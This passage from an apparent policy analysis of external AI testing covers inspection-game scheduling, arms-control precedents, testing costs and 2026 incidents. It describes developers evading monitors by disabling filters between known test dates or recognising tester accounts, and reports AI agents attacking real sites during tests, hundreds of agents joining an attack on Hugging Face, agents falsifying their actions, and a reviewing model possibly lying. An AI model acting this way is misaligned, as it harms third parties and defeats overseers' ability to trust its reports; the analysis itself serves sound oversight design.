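A patent owner can ask the patent office to refuse a repeated challenge, but the office decides. In voluntary AI testing, the developer whose product is being tested usually decides whether to admit the tester again. If the developer alone applied the seven factors, it could call any unwelcome retest staging.

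Repeated challenges by unrelated parties also have more value in AI testing than in patent disputes. C4IP, which supports tighter limits, complains in *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026) that a patent owner who defeats one challenger must start again with the next. It cites a patent office study in which 35% of petitions targeted a patent that an earlier petition had challenged. The burden on the owner is real, and developers face a similar one, but a second lab that repeats a test can show whether the first result was a fluke.

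Limits on formal challenges don't necessarily stop people from challenging. Petitions for inter partes review, a way to challenge US patents, fell 84% from a year earlier to 57 in the second quarter of 2026, according to National Law Review's *PTAB Panels Regain Merits-Based Institution as Reexamination Filings Rise*. Over the same period, requests for re-examination, which the patent office conducts without the challenger's continued participation, reached a record 331. Many challengers had apparently switched to re-examination because it was still available.

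Someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't need the developer's permission to try again. Even if the developer refuses the lab's second request, the attachment technique is still public, and an attacker can use it on the assistant the same day.

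## How to schedule a limited number of tests

Suppose the university lab and the developer of the email assistant agree on four tests a year. The developer has promised to run a filter that checks incoming messages for hidden instructions. The filter slows the product down, so the developer would gain by switching it off whenever nobody is testing. The usefulness of the tests then depends on when they happen and how much the developer knows about the dates.

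### Four schedules

| Schedule | What the developer could do between tests | What the tester could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | Switch the filter off after one test and on again before the next | Any failure that begins and ends between two dates |
| Random dates | Take a chance early, or wait until the tester has used up her tests | Failures that fall in a long gap |
| After an update or incident | Split a large change into small ones, or report an incident late | Slow decline, and new attacks on an unchanged product |
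| Continuous presence | Keep some systems out of the tester's sight, or give her little data | Failures outside what she can see |

Tests on fixed dates are easy to staff, and Illinois law already sets a fixed schedule by requiring a yearly audit. But fixed dates work badly against a developer that wants to cheat. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulated a firm that reports a measurement over twelve rounds, four of which an auditor checks. When the firm knew which four, it reported honestly in those and exaggerated by five percentage points in the other eight, and the auditor never caught it.

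Random dates failed in the same way if the firm knew them in advance. When the auditor kept them secret, she caught the exaggeration in all 30 simulated runs, usually within the first few rounds. The simulation contains no data on real firms, and the researchers wrote the cheating strategies themselves, so it can't show how often companies cheat in this way.

A tester can save tests by running them only when something has changed, but the developer usually learns of the change first and may decide whether it counts. None of the three product changes behind the Claude Code complaints affected the API, so a tester waiting for a new model would not have retested after any of them. Burnat and Davidson also tried having an auditor check two fixed rounds and, if she found a gap, every round after it. When a firm always exaggerated, this halved the misreporting in unchecked rounds compared with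 checking every third round, but a firm that knew which two rounds were fixed never triggered the extra checks.

An embedded assessor comes closest to continuous presence, but even an auditor who checks every round can fail if the firm controls how much evidence she gets. In the simulation, a report based on 1,000 cases had a margin of error of about 3 points, so the auditor could detect a 5-point exaggeration. With 100 cases, the margin was nearly 10 points, too large to detect the same exaggeration. A rule requiring at least 500 cases exposed this tactic at the first check, although it would also flag an honest firm that had only 100 cases to report.

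### Dresher's inspection game

The mathematics of choosing secret test dates comes from arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) used a game to study an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as earth tremors that might be nuclear tests. The same game applies equally well to the lab and the filter.

A tester has m tests to use over n months. The developer can violate the agreement at most once, by switching the filter off for a month. Each month the tester decides whether to test and the developer decides whether to violate, and neither knows the other's choice. Afterwards the developer learns whether she tested, so it knows how many tests she has left. A test always catches a violation in the same month. The tester's payoff is +1 if she catches a violation, −1 if she misses one and 0 if the developer complies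 throughout. The developer's payoff is the opposite.

The smallest interesting case has two months and one test. Let p be the probability that she tests in the first month.

- If the developer violates in the first month, she catches it with probability p and misses it otherwise. Her average payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.
- If the developer complies in the first month, it waits to see what she does. With probability p she has used her only test, and it violates safely in the second month, which gives her −1. Otherwise she still has the test, so it complies and she gets 0. Her average payoff is −p.

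The developer will pick whichever option is worse for her, so she does best by making them equal:

2p − 1 = −p

This gives p = 1/3 and an average payoff of −1/3. She should test in the first month with probability 1/3 and otherwise save the test for the second. An early test is less useful because the developer then knows that there will be no test in the second month.

Longer games can be solved using the values of shorter ones. With three months and one test, a violation in the first month again gives her an expected payoff of 2p − 1. If the developer complies that month, she enters the last two months with either no tests (worth −1) or one test (worth −1/3, as calculated above). Setting 2p − 1 equal to −p − (1 − p)/3 gives p = 1/4 and an expected payoff of −1/2.

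The general value of the game is

V(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i months out of n. For twelve months and four tests, this is −330/(1 + 12 + 66 + 220 + 495) = −330/794, or about −0.42.

| Tests in twelve months | Chance of a test in the first month | Tester's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | −0.85 |
| 4 | 29% | −0.42 |
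| 6 | 41% | −0.18 |
| 8 | 48% | −0.04 |
| 12 | 100% | 0 |

With no tests, the developer would violate without being caught and the payoff would be −1. One well-hidden test therefore removes about 15% of the developer's expected gain from violating, four remove 58% and six remove 82%. If the developer knew the dates, even eleven tests would remove none of it, because the developer would violate in the one month without a test.

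The value of −0.42 also means that a tester who plays well will use up all four tests before December 42% of the time. A patient developer can comply until the tests run out and then violate.

Picking four of the twelve months at random, with equal chances, is noticeably worse. December then gets a test in only one year out of three. In the other years, the developer reaches December knowing that the tester has no tests left, so the tester's payoff is at best −0.67. The right odds depend on how many months and tests remain. With four tests, the chance of a test is 29% in the first month. In the second month, it rises to 31% if the tester has not yet used a test and falls to 24% if she has.

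### Repeated violations and published odds

Dresher worked out the value of the game but not the best odds for each month. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives those odds and also allows several violations with different rewards. Suppose there are four tests over twelve months, and the developer may violate every month until the tester catches it, keeping its earlier gains. If it gains 1 from each successful violation and loses 1 when caught, it can expect a net gain of about 1.0, compared with 0.42 when it may violate only once and 12 when nobody tests.

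The tester's best odds are the same however many violations the developer plans, which helps because she can't know what happened in the months when she didn't test. She can also draw all her dates in January and leave the sealed list with a third party. If the developer later accuses her of choosing the moment when its product was weakest, the list will show that she didn't.

Larger penalties can replace some tests. If the penalty for getting caught is three times the gain from a successful violation, the developer's expected gain with four tests falls from 0.42 to 0.15, slightly lower than with six tests and the original penalty.

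In Dresher's version, the tester is pleased to catch a violation. A real tester would probably prefer that the developer had kept the filter on. Von Stengel shows that such a tester gains by announcing her odds of testing and committing to them, because the developer then complies as long as she has tests left. If a caught violation is half as bad for her as a missed one, the announcement reduces her expected loss in the two-month game from 2/3 to 1/3. She publishes only the odds and keeps the dates secret. The developer must be able to check that she follows the published odds, for example by verifying the random draw afterwards.

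Von Stengel also suggests that an agreement could set a frequency of inspection instead of a fixed number. If the lab tests each month with probability 1/3, it still averages four tests a year, but the developer can never conclude that the tests have run out. A single violation then gains the developer 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33 on average, which is less than the 0.42 under a quota of four. The disadvantage is that the budget is unpredictable, because the lab would run seven or more tests in about one year in fifteen.

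### Missed failures, accidents and visible traffic

Dresher assumes that a test never misses a failure. A test for a missing filter may come close to this, because an attack that works 30% of the time has a more than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. But a round of 100 attempts will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts.

If a test has a chance d of catching a violation in the same month, the two-month calculation gives a payoff of −1/(1 + 2d), or about −0.38 when d is 0.8. This formula holds only if d is at least one half. Below that, with equal stakes, the developer gains on average by violating even in a month when it is certain to be tested. So for a subtle weakening of the safeguards, a few thorough rounds may deter more than many quick ones.

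*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same idea to audits of how companies handle data. In its example, an auditor examines 8 of 20 controls and notices 80% of the faults in those she examines, so she has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three. A second audit would raise the chance from 32% to 54%, while perfect detection in a single audit would raise it only to 40%. These figures don't support the text's conclusion that the timing of audits matters less than the detection rate within each. Better detection may still be the cheaper option, because automated checks cost very little to repeat.

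The abstract of *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* says how an inspector should divide her effort between two parties. She should spread it if each extra unit adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, and concentrate it on one party, chosen at random, if each adds more. Repeated prompts add less each time, so they favor spreading. If a lab divides 3,000 attempts equally between two developers, it has a 78% chance, for each developer, of finding a failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts. If it uses them all on one developer chosen at random, the chance for each is about 48%. But when most of the work goes into building a test before it can find anything, splitting a small amount of effort may leave the lab with two unfinished tests.

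Many AI failures, including those in Claude Code, involve no intention to cheat. The timing of an accident doesn't depend on the test dates, so regular spacing works well. If a fault appears at a random time and stays until somebody finds it, a test every three months finds it after 1.5 months on average. Tests at entirely random times, averaging four a year, take three months on average. The lab could announce two of its four dates, six months apart, and keep the other two secret. Against a cheating developer, this would give −0.64 instead of −0.42.

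Short-lived accidental faults are harder to catch with any of these schedules. An instruction telling Claude Code to keep answers short was in place for four days, and a quarterly test would have had roughly a one in twenty chance of falling within that period. Hourly automatic checks are better suited to such faults.

For AI, the most important assumption is that the developer learns of a test only afterwards. Hiding a missile takes time, but a developer can switch on a filter for a single account as soon as it recognises the tester. If it recognises her every time, her tests detect nothing, even on secret dates. If it recognises her 60% of the time, d is at most 0.4, which is too low to deter a violation with equal stakes. She needs ordinary-looking accounts as well as secret dates, or a power like the European Commission's to have tracking logs disabled.

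Some AI research assigns a cost to each inspection instead of fixing the number of inspections. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model. The company chooses how thoroughly to remove the data, and the auditor chooses how intensively to inspect. The auditor's payoff is expected income from fines minus the cost of auditing. This helps to compare the cost of inspection with its results, but the payoff is a poor measure of public safety because the auditor collects no fines from a company that she has deterred completely.

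### New START's annual quota

Nuclear treaties have used quotas much like Dresher's. New START, which limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, gave each country 18 on-site inspections a year. Ten were for sites with deployed weapons and eight for sites with only non-deployed ones (Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, 2012). By October of the treaty's second year, the United States had used 14 of that year's inspections and Russia 12 (US State Department, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*).

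As in Dresher's game, each side could count how many inspections the other had left. The United States had only one inspection of deployed weapons left for about four months. One inspection in four periods has a value of −0.6 in the game, but the United States was in a much better position than that because inspections were only part of the system. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, Russia gave 48 hours' notice before certain new missiles left the factory, and satellites could monitor weapons between inspections. Inspectors could compare what they saw with what the other side had declared. For AI models, a signed record of every version and filter setting could serve a similar purpose, though somebody would have to check that the record was complete.

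The earlier START I treaty allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, but one New START visit to a base with deployed weapons could do the work of two earlier ones. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation therefore argued that New START's 18 inspections were equivalent to 28, and that they had to cover only 35 sites instead of 70. By that measure, annual inspections per site doubled from 0.4 to 0.8. Counting each visit once, they rose to only about 0.5. Similarly, if a developer offers fewer rounds of testing with deeper access, each round may reveal more, but more months will go unchecked.

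The quota was useful only while both governments allowed inspectors in. They suspended inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*). *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reports that Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and announced in February 2023 that it was suspending its participation in New START. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

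### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines routine inspections with inspections on suspicion. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries them out, made 200 routine inspections of industrial sites in 2024 (OPCW, 2025). A member state that suspects another of breaking the convention can request a challenge inspection at short notice.

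A state could abuse this right to harass a rival or look for commercial secrets, so the convention lets the OPCW's Executive Council stop a request by a three-quarters majority (OPCW, *Executive Council*). The council has 41 members, according to FDD (2024), a US think tank, so 31 must vote to stop the inspection, and the accused state cannot stop it alone. A similar rule for AI would take the decision away from the developer and let a second round go ahead unless a large majority of an outside panel judged the request abusive.

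No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States had many occasions to do so. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites research that documented at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria's civil war and attributed about 98% of them to the government. States instead asked the OPCW for special missions in countries including Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

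An unused right may still discourage violations, but this one did not prevent the attacks in Syria. The special missions suggest that governments wanted investigations but preferred a less confrontational way to get them. An AI tester who depends on a developer for her next contract might be similarly reluctant to make a formal accusation.

Inspections at short notice also require preparation. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter their countries, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies. An AI tester would need working accounts, access keys and software before an incident, since setting them up afterwards could take most of the time available for testing.

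### Treaty devices in AI proposals

Several proposals for international AI agreements borrow these methods, mainly to check computing hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats New START's 18 structured inspections as a precedent for visits to data centres and also suggests challenge inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes challenge inspections of facilities that may have exceeded a limit on computing power.

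*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) borrows the idea of continuous presence from the START treaty. Both sides would jointly monitor a data centre's fences and entrances so that nobody could secretly move chips in or out. The report rates this as highly feasible within two years. The draft treaty explained in *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, from If Anyone Builds It, copies the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for demanding an explanation from another state, but cuts the time for a reply from ten days to five because digital developments spread quickly.

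These methods work better for inspecting chips than for testing model behaviour. Inspectors can count chips, and moving thousands of them takes time and leaves traces, so one visit provides evidence about the weeks around it. A test of the email assistant's filter shows only that the filter was working for that account at that moment. If the lab could read tamper-resistant logs of when the filter was on, a single visit could cover the whole period since the previous visit, and it would matter much less whether the developer knew the date in advance.

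## What each round costs and delays

In the inspection game, the number of tests is given, but each real round uses the tester's money and staff, takes up the time of the developer's engineers, and can delay a release, a repair or a public warning. In summer 2026 some rounds also affected people who had no part in the testing.

| Cost | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|
| Testers' staff, computing and security | The tester and her funders, or the developer if it supplies free computing |
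| Liaison, access, supervision and repairs | The developer |
| A later release or update | The developer and its customers |
| A later public report | Users and anyone else exposed to the flaw |
| Harm from the test itself | Whoever the test reaches, including strangers |

### More money than people

Donors have given evaluators much more money since 2024, when METR received about $17 million through a collaborative funding initiative (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). In a progress report, METR (2025) wrote that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. It has since secured commitments of around $71 million over six months, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. That is nearly five times the $15 million it had hoped for.

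METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organization was short of talent rather than money. METR then had around 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. At that size, the new commitments come to about $2 million per employee.

Like METR, Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI progress, has new money. It lists a grant of $22.7 million from October 2026 and another of $600,000 for computing from July. But Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organizations in the world.

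Because so few people are qualified to do this work, short notice limits what they can test. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a pre-release test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model but received four, and had to reduce the scope of its assessment. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

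Testers also have to pay for security. In March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May attackers probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it increased its spending on security. A university lab that wants access to unreleased models would face similar costs before its first round.

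These budgets also pay for research, so they don't show what a single round costs. Developers advertise their bug bounty prizes, but these don't include the cost of the staff who read the reports and fix the flaws. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident provides a better figure. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that they used roughly $400,000 of API credits in six days on site. OpenAI supplied the credits free and METR took no payment for the work.

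Computing probably cost more than the investigators' time. Even at METR's top advertised salary, three people working full time for the four weeks from the agreement to publication would together have earned about $116,000. But incidents on this scale are unusual, and automated checks for a changed endpoint cost almost nothing by comparison.

Some costs fall when testers repeat their work. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large evaluations, and at least one other group, a government unit, has used it. In 2026, METR also assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for risks from misalignment than one-off assessments of a model at release. Periodic assessments could also be cheaper per model, because one access agreement could cover several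 models.

### Six days to read 1,300 transcripts

The Hugging Face investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of AI agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the exchange and about 700 had joined the attack.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 5 million tokens, or about 3.75 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read one transcript and about 160 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI raised their rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. Assuming the same average length, processing every transcript once would take about 16 minutes at the third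 visit's limit, compared with nearly three hours at the original limit.

The investigators significantly expanded and revised their report after each return to the site. Until the third visit, for instance, they had thought a leading agent's name referred to a phase of a project. During the first two visits, from July 29 to 31 and on August 5 and 6, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps, and for the third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search, including some the investigators already had.

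The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the three people then struggled to check. In the version of the report published by Redwood Research, the nonprofit where Greenblatt worked, the investigators give three reasons for doubt:

- The agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and there are probably others that they never found.
- GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may make the attackers look more reasonable, or more impressive, than they were.
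- GPT-5.6 Sol may have lied. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have.

Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analysis was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported. But without AI help, the investigators could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

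The records were also incomplete. The investigators think they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. More than 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had deliberately falsified, though all the cases found were small experiments. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and restricted, and they had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs. So the report is good evidence that hundreds of agents worked together on the attack, but it is weaker evidence about their motives and can't show whether the same thing could happen again.

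### The developer's time and the public's wait

The investigation also took up the developer's staff time. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who were busy with the company's own inquiry. Other staff had to assemble the datasets, raise the limits and decide what to redact. Wijk and colleagues wanted to know when each action happened, but OpenAI said it could not reconstruct this within its limits on time and computing. It retrieved exact times for 20 actions, which the investigators used to check their estimates for the rest.

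A delayed release can cost far more than staff time. If a new model would earn an extra $100,000 a day, holding it back for 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, would cost $2.8 million. Testing a deployed model avoids this cost unless the developer has to suspend the product.

Holding back a repair for a retest leaves users exposed to the old flaw, so the developer of the email assistant should usually release the new filter first and let the university lab attack it afterwards. The developer has a better reason to wait if the repair could cause a worse failure, such as deleting legitimate messages.

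The public also has to wait for results. The last significant attack on Hugging Face was on July 13, and the outside report appeared 44 days later, on August 26. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on terms 16 days after the attack, and the report was published ten days after the last visit. The investigators' private report included more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the two sides negotiated how to describe other redactions.

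The investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that this concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

### When tests reached real targets

Between July 25 and 28, 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing acted against real people and organizations. The institute had told them to break into a simulated network, given them internet access so they could work as a real attacker might, and switched off some safety filters to measure their full abilities. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes these conditions as deliberately permissive.

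The institute ran the test 122 times across several models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 runs (about 8%), according to Cyber Daily. The attempts failed and, to the institute's knowledge, caused no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, as quoted by Willison. Two of the actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. Reuters identified Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 as one of the models that acted without authorization.

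OpenAI (2026) notes in its account of the incident that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. The institute considers this a possible cause. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute's technical report lists it as one of five contributing factors.

A second set of incidents began when Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several developers, accidentally left an exercise connected to the internet because of a configuration error. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. An OpenAI model attacked the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and used login details it found there. By August 4, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its review was not finished.

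Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents with other developers' models in the same testing environment. Anthropic worked with Irregular to review its own incidents. It disclosed three on July 30 and blamed them on an error in an outside tester's environment. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. When a few firms test for most developers, one faulty setup can cause the same harm with several companies' models.

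In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR has so far found no evidence that its agents hacked anyone outside them. UK AISI and Irregular were testing hacking skills with safeguards reduced, and most other tests carry far less of this risk.

### New controls and slower rounds

UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it and stopped the related evaluations. Irregular also paused its tests and later added safeguards to its environment.

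After the cyber incidents, Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks. Reuters reported on August 31 that the evaluations had resumed, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported the same, but Gizmodo wrote that Anthropic's post gave no date for lifting the pause. Anthropic also briefly stopped its internal evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

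Three sets of changes followed or were under way by the end of August:

- Anthropic tightened containment and monitoring, and made new requests of every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber protections. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, some high-risk training environments would stay closed until people had reviewed them.
- OpenAI announced a review of how it approves third-party tests. The review would cover requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring, and the conditions for stopping a test.
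- Irregular began writing a guide to running cybersecurity tests safely, to which OpenAI planned to contribute.

None of the three organizations has said how much time these controls add to a round. Most of the work probably comes at the start, because a tester who has built an isolated environment can use it again. Approvals are more likely to slow repeated testing if every round needs a new one. A one-week approval would take up about 8% of the time between quarterly tests and about 23% between monthly tests.

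Developers could limit the delay by approving several rounds at once and requiring a new decision only when the tester asks for something riskier, such as internet access. Monitoring should usually stay on, since it alerted UK AISI. It should also record enough for the tester to distinguish an interrupted run from a failed one.

### A testing interval based on cost

Flaws stay in the product for months if tests are too rare, but the lab and the developer spend more than they save if tests are too frequent. A simple model balances the spending against the time that flaws remain in the product.

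Suppose a round costs C and takes place every T months. Flaws appear at a steady rate of λ a month, and each does harm worth h a month until a round finds it. Testing costs C/T a month on average. A flaw that appears at a random moment waits T/2 months for the next round and does hT/2 of harm in that time. With λ new flaws a month, the total average cost per month is

C/T + λhT/2

To find the lowest cost, set the derivative with respect to T to zero:

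−C/T² + λh/2 = 0

T = √(2C/(λh))

With invented values of C = $200,000, λ = 0.5 and h = $100,000, the best interval is √8, or about 2.8 months.

| Months between rounds | Testing cost per month | Harm per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| 2.8 | $71,000 | $70,000 | $141,000 |
| 4 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| 6 | $33,000 | $150,000 | $183,000 |
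| 12 | $17,000 | $300,000 | $317,000 |

The total hardly changes for testing intervals between two and four months, so rough estimates are enough. If the true harm is twice the estimate, testing at the interval calculated from that estimate raises the total only about 6% above its lowest possible value.

In this model, the developer repairs each flaw as soon as a round finds it. If repairs take a month, each flaw does another $100,000 of harm, which adds $50,000 to the monthly total regardless of the interval between rounds. The best T stays the same, but in this example speeding up repairs would save far more than fine-tuning the schedule.

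It also assumes that flaws appear steadily and by accident, so it does not suit cases where most flaws arrive with updates or where the developer weakens safeguards on purpose.

The cost of each round, C, should include any harm the tests cause. If each round has a 10% chance of an accident that costs $500,000, its expected cost rises by $50,000 and the best interval lengthens to about 3.2 months. Better containment is worth paying for if it costs less than the harm it prevents.

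### Partial retests, missed flaws and catastrophes

A partial retest can fill the gap between full rounds. Suppose it costs $20,000 and finds every flaw of the familiar kinds, which make up half the total. With one partial retest halfway between full rounds, the familiar flaws wait T/4 months on average and the others still wait T/2. The monthly cost becomes

$220,000/T + $18,750 × T

The best gap between full rounds is now about 3.4 months, and the total falls from $141,000 to about $128,000 a month. Replacing the full rounds altogether would be a mistake, because nobody would ever find the unfamiliar half of the flaws, even at the 0.9-month interval that the original formula gives for $20,000.

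Even a full round may miss a flaw. If each round independently finds it with probability d, the average wait rises from T/2 to T(1/d − 1/2), and the best interval becomes

T = √(C/(λh(1/d − 1/2)))

When d is 0.5, this gives about 1.6 months instead of 2.8. The tester should come back sooner because she will often need a second try.

More frequent rounds don't help find a flaw that every round misses. Suppose the test can't detect a fifth of flaws. The timing of the rounds affects only how soon the other four fifths are found, so the useful value of λ falls to 0.4 and the formula gives a longer interval of 3.2 months. The product is no safer, and the flaws the test can't detect accumulate at 1.2 a year.

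Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment as severe as that seen in its incidents. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. Running the old audits more often might not have revealed the problem.

The formula is much less reliable when it includes catastrophic harm. Suppose each undiscovered flaw also has a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of causing $10 billion of damage. That adds $1 million to h and shortens the interval to about 26 days. The interval would be two months if the chance were ten times lower, and about nine days if it were ten times higher. Nobody could estimate such a chance precisely enough to choose between these schedules.

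A limit on the risk may be a better guide than an average cost. At a 1 in 10,000 chance per month, testing every 2.8 months leaves a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,200. Keeping that risk below 1 in 10,000 would require a round every ten days, whatever the cost. If each round takes 20 business days, no schedule of separate rounds can achieve this. The developer would have to rely on continuous monitoring or withhold the dangerous feature until there was better evidence of its safety.

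### Whose costs count

The developer and the tester can accept the same formula and still disagree about the interval between rounds, because they count different costs. Suppose the developer pays $80,000 of each $200,000 round and the tester pays the rest. Suppose also that a flaw does $100,000 of harm a month to users and other people, but only $20,000 of this reaches the developer, through lost customers and legal claims.

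| Who calculates | Cost of a round | Harm per flaw per month | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $80,000 | $20,000 | 4.0 months |
| Lab acting for the public | $120,000 | $100,000 | 2.2 months |
| Everyone's costs together | $200,000 | $100,000 | 2.8 months |

The developer ignores most of the harm, so it tests too rarely, while the lab tests too often because it doesn't count the engineers' time. If each round also delayed an update, costing the developer $100,000, the developer would lengthen its interval to six months. A tester paid by the round has an incentive to test more often.

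METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses significant amounts of free tokens from them. Free tokens lower the tester's costs, so she prefers shorter intervals between rounds, but the developer has to cover the cost of the computing. The developer can then slow the testing by providing fewer free tokens, without formally refusing a round.

Fines or liability could bring the developer's preferred testing interval closer to the one that minimizes everyone's combined costs. If they raised the developer's share of the harm from $20,000 to $40,000 a month, its preferred interval would fall from 4 months to 2.8. The two intervals would then match, because the developer would bear 40% of both the harm and the cost of each round.

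## How developers and external testers weigh the limits

Developers and testers can agree on how often to test but still disagree about who chooses the questions and who decides what the public learns. Both disagreements became public in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating terms for embedded assessors, external testers who work inside a company for weeks or months with access to internal material.

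### From pledges in September to contracts in November

On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company. He was matching a pledge from Anthropic, according to the AI newsletter thezvi. Reuters reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed the evaluators' "editorial independence" a few days later.

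Later that month, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but the accord contains no details on how to carry it out. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the companies' participation is voluntary.

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said its evaluators would be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Anthropic was still working out the details of access and reporting when it named Faculty.

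In a public letter, evaluators asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In October METR followed with a proposal for assessing alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. The proposal included a broad survey of misbehaviour in a developer's AI agents. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions would have, Mother Jones reported.

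In private negotiations, both companies offered evaluators less than they had pledged. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By October 8, Anthropic had apparently softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

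These replies leave the companies with considerable control. Anthropic confirmed that it wants to approve newcomers' reports. OpenAI, even without approving the whole text, can remove the evidence that makes a conclusion convincing.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi pointed out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

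### What the four assessors may examine

The terms below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI's announcement. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its answers.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
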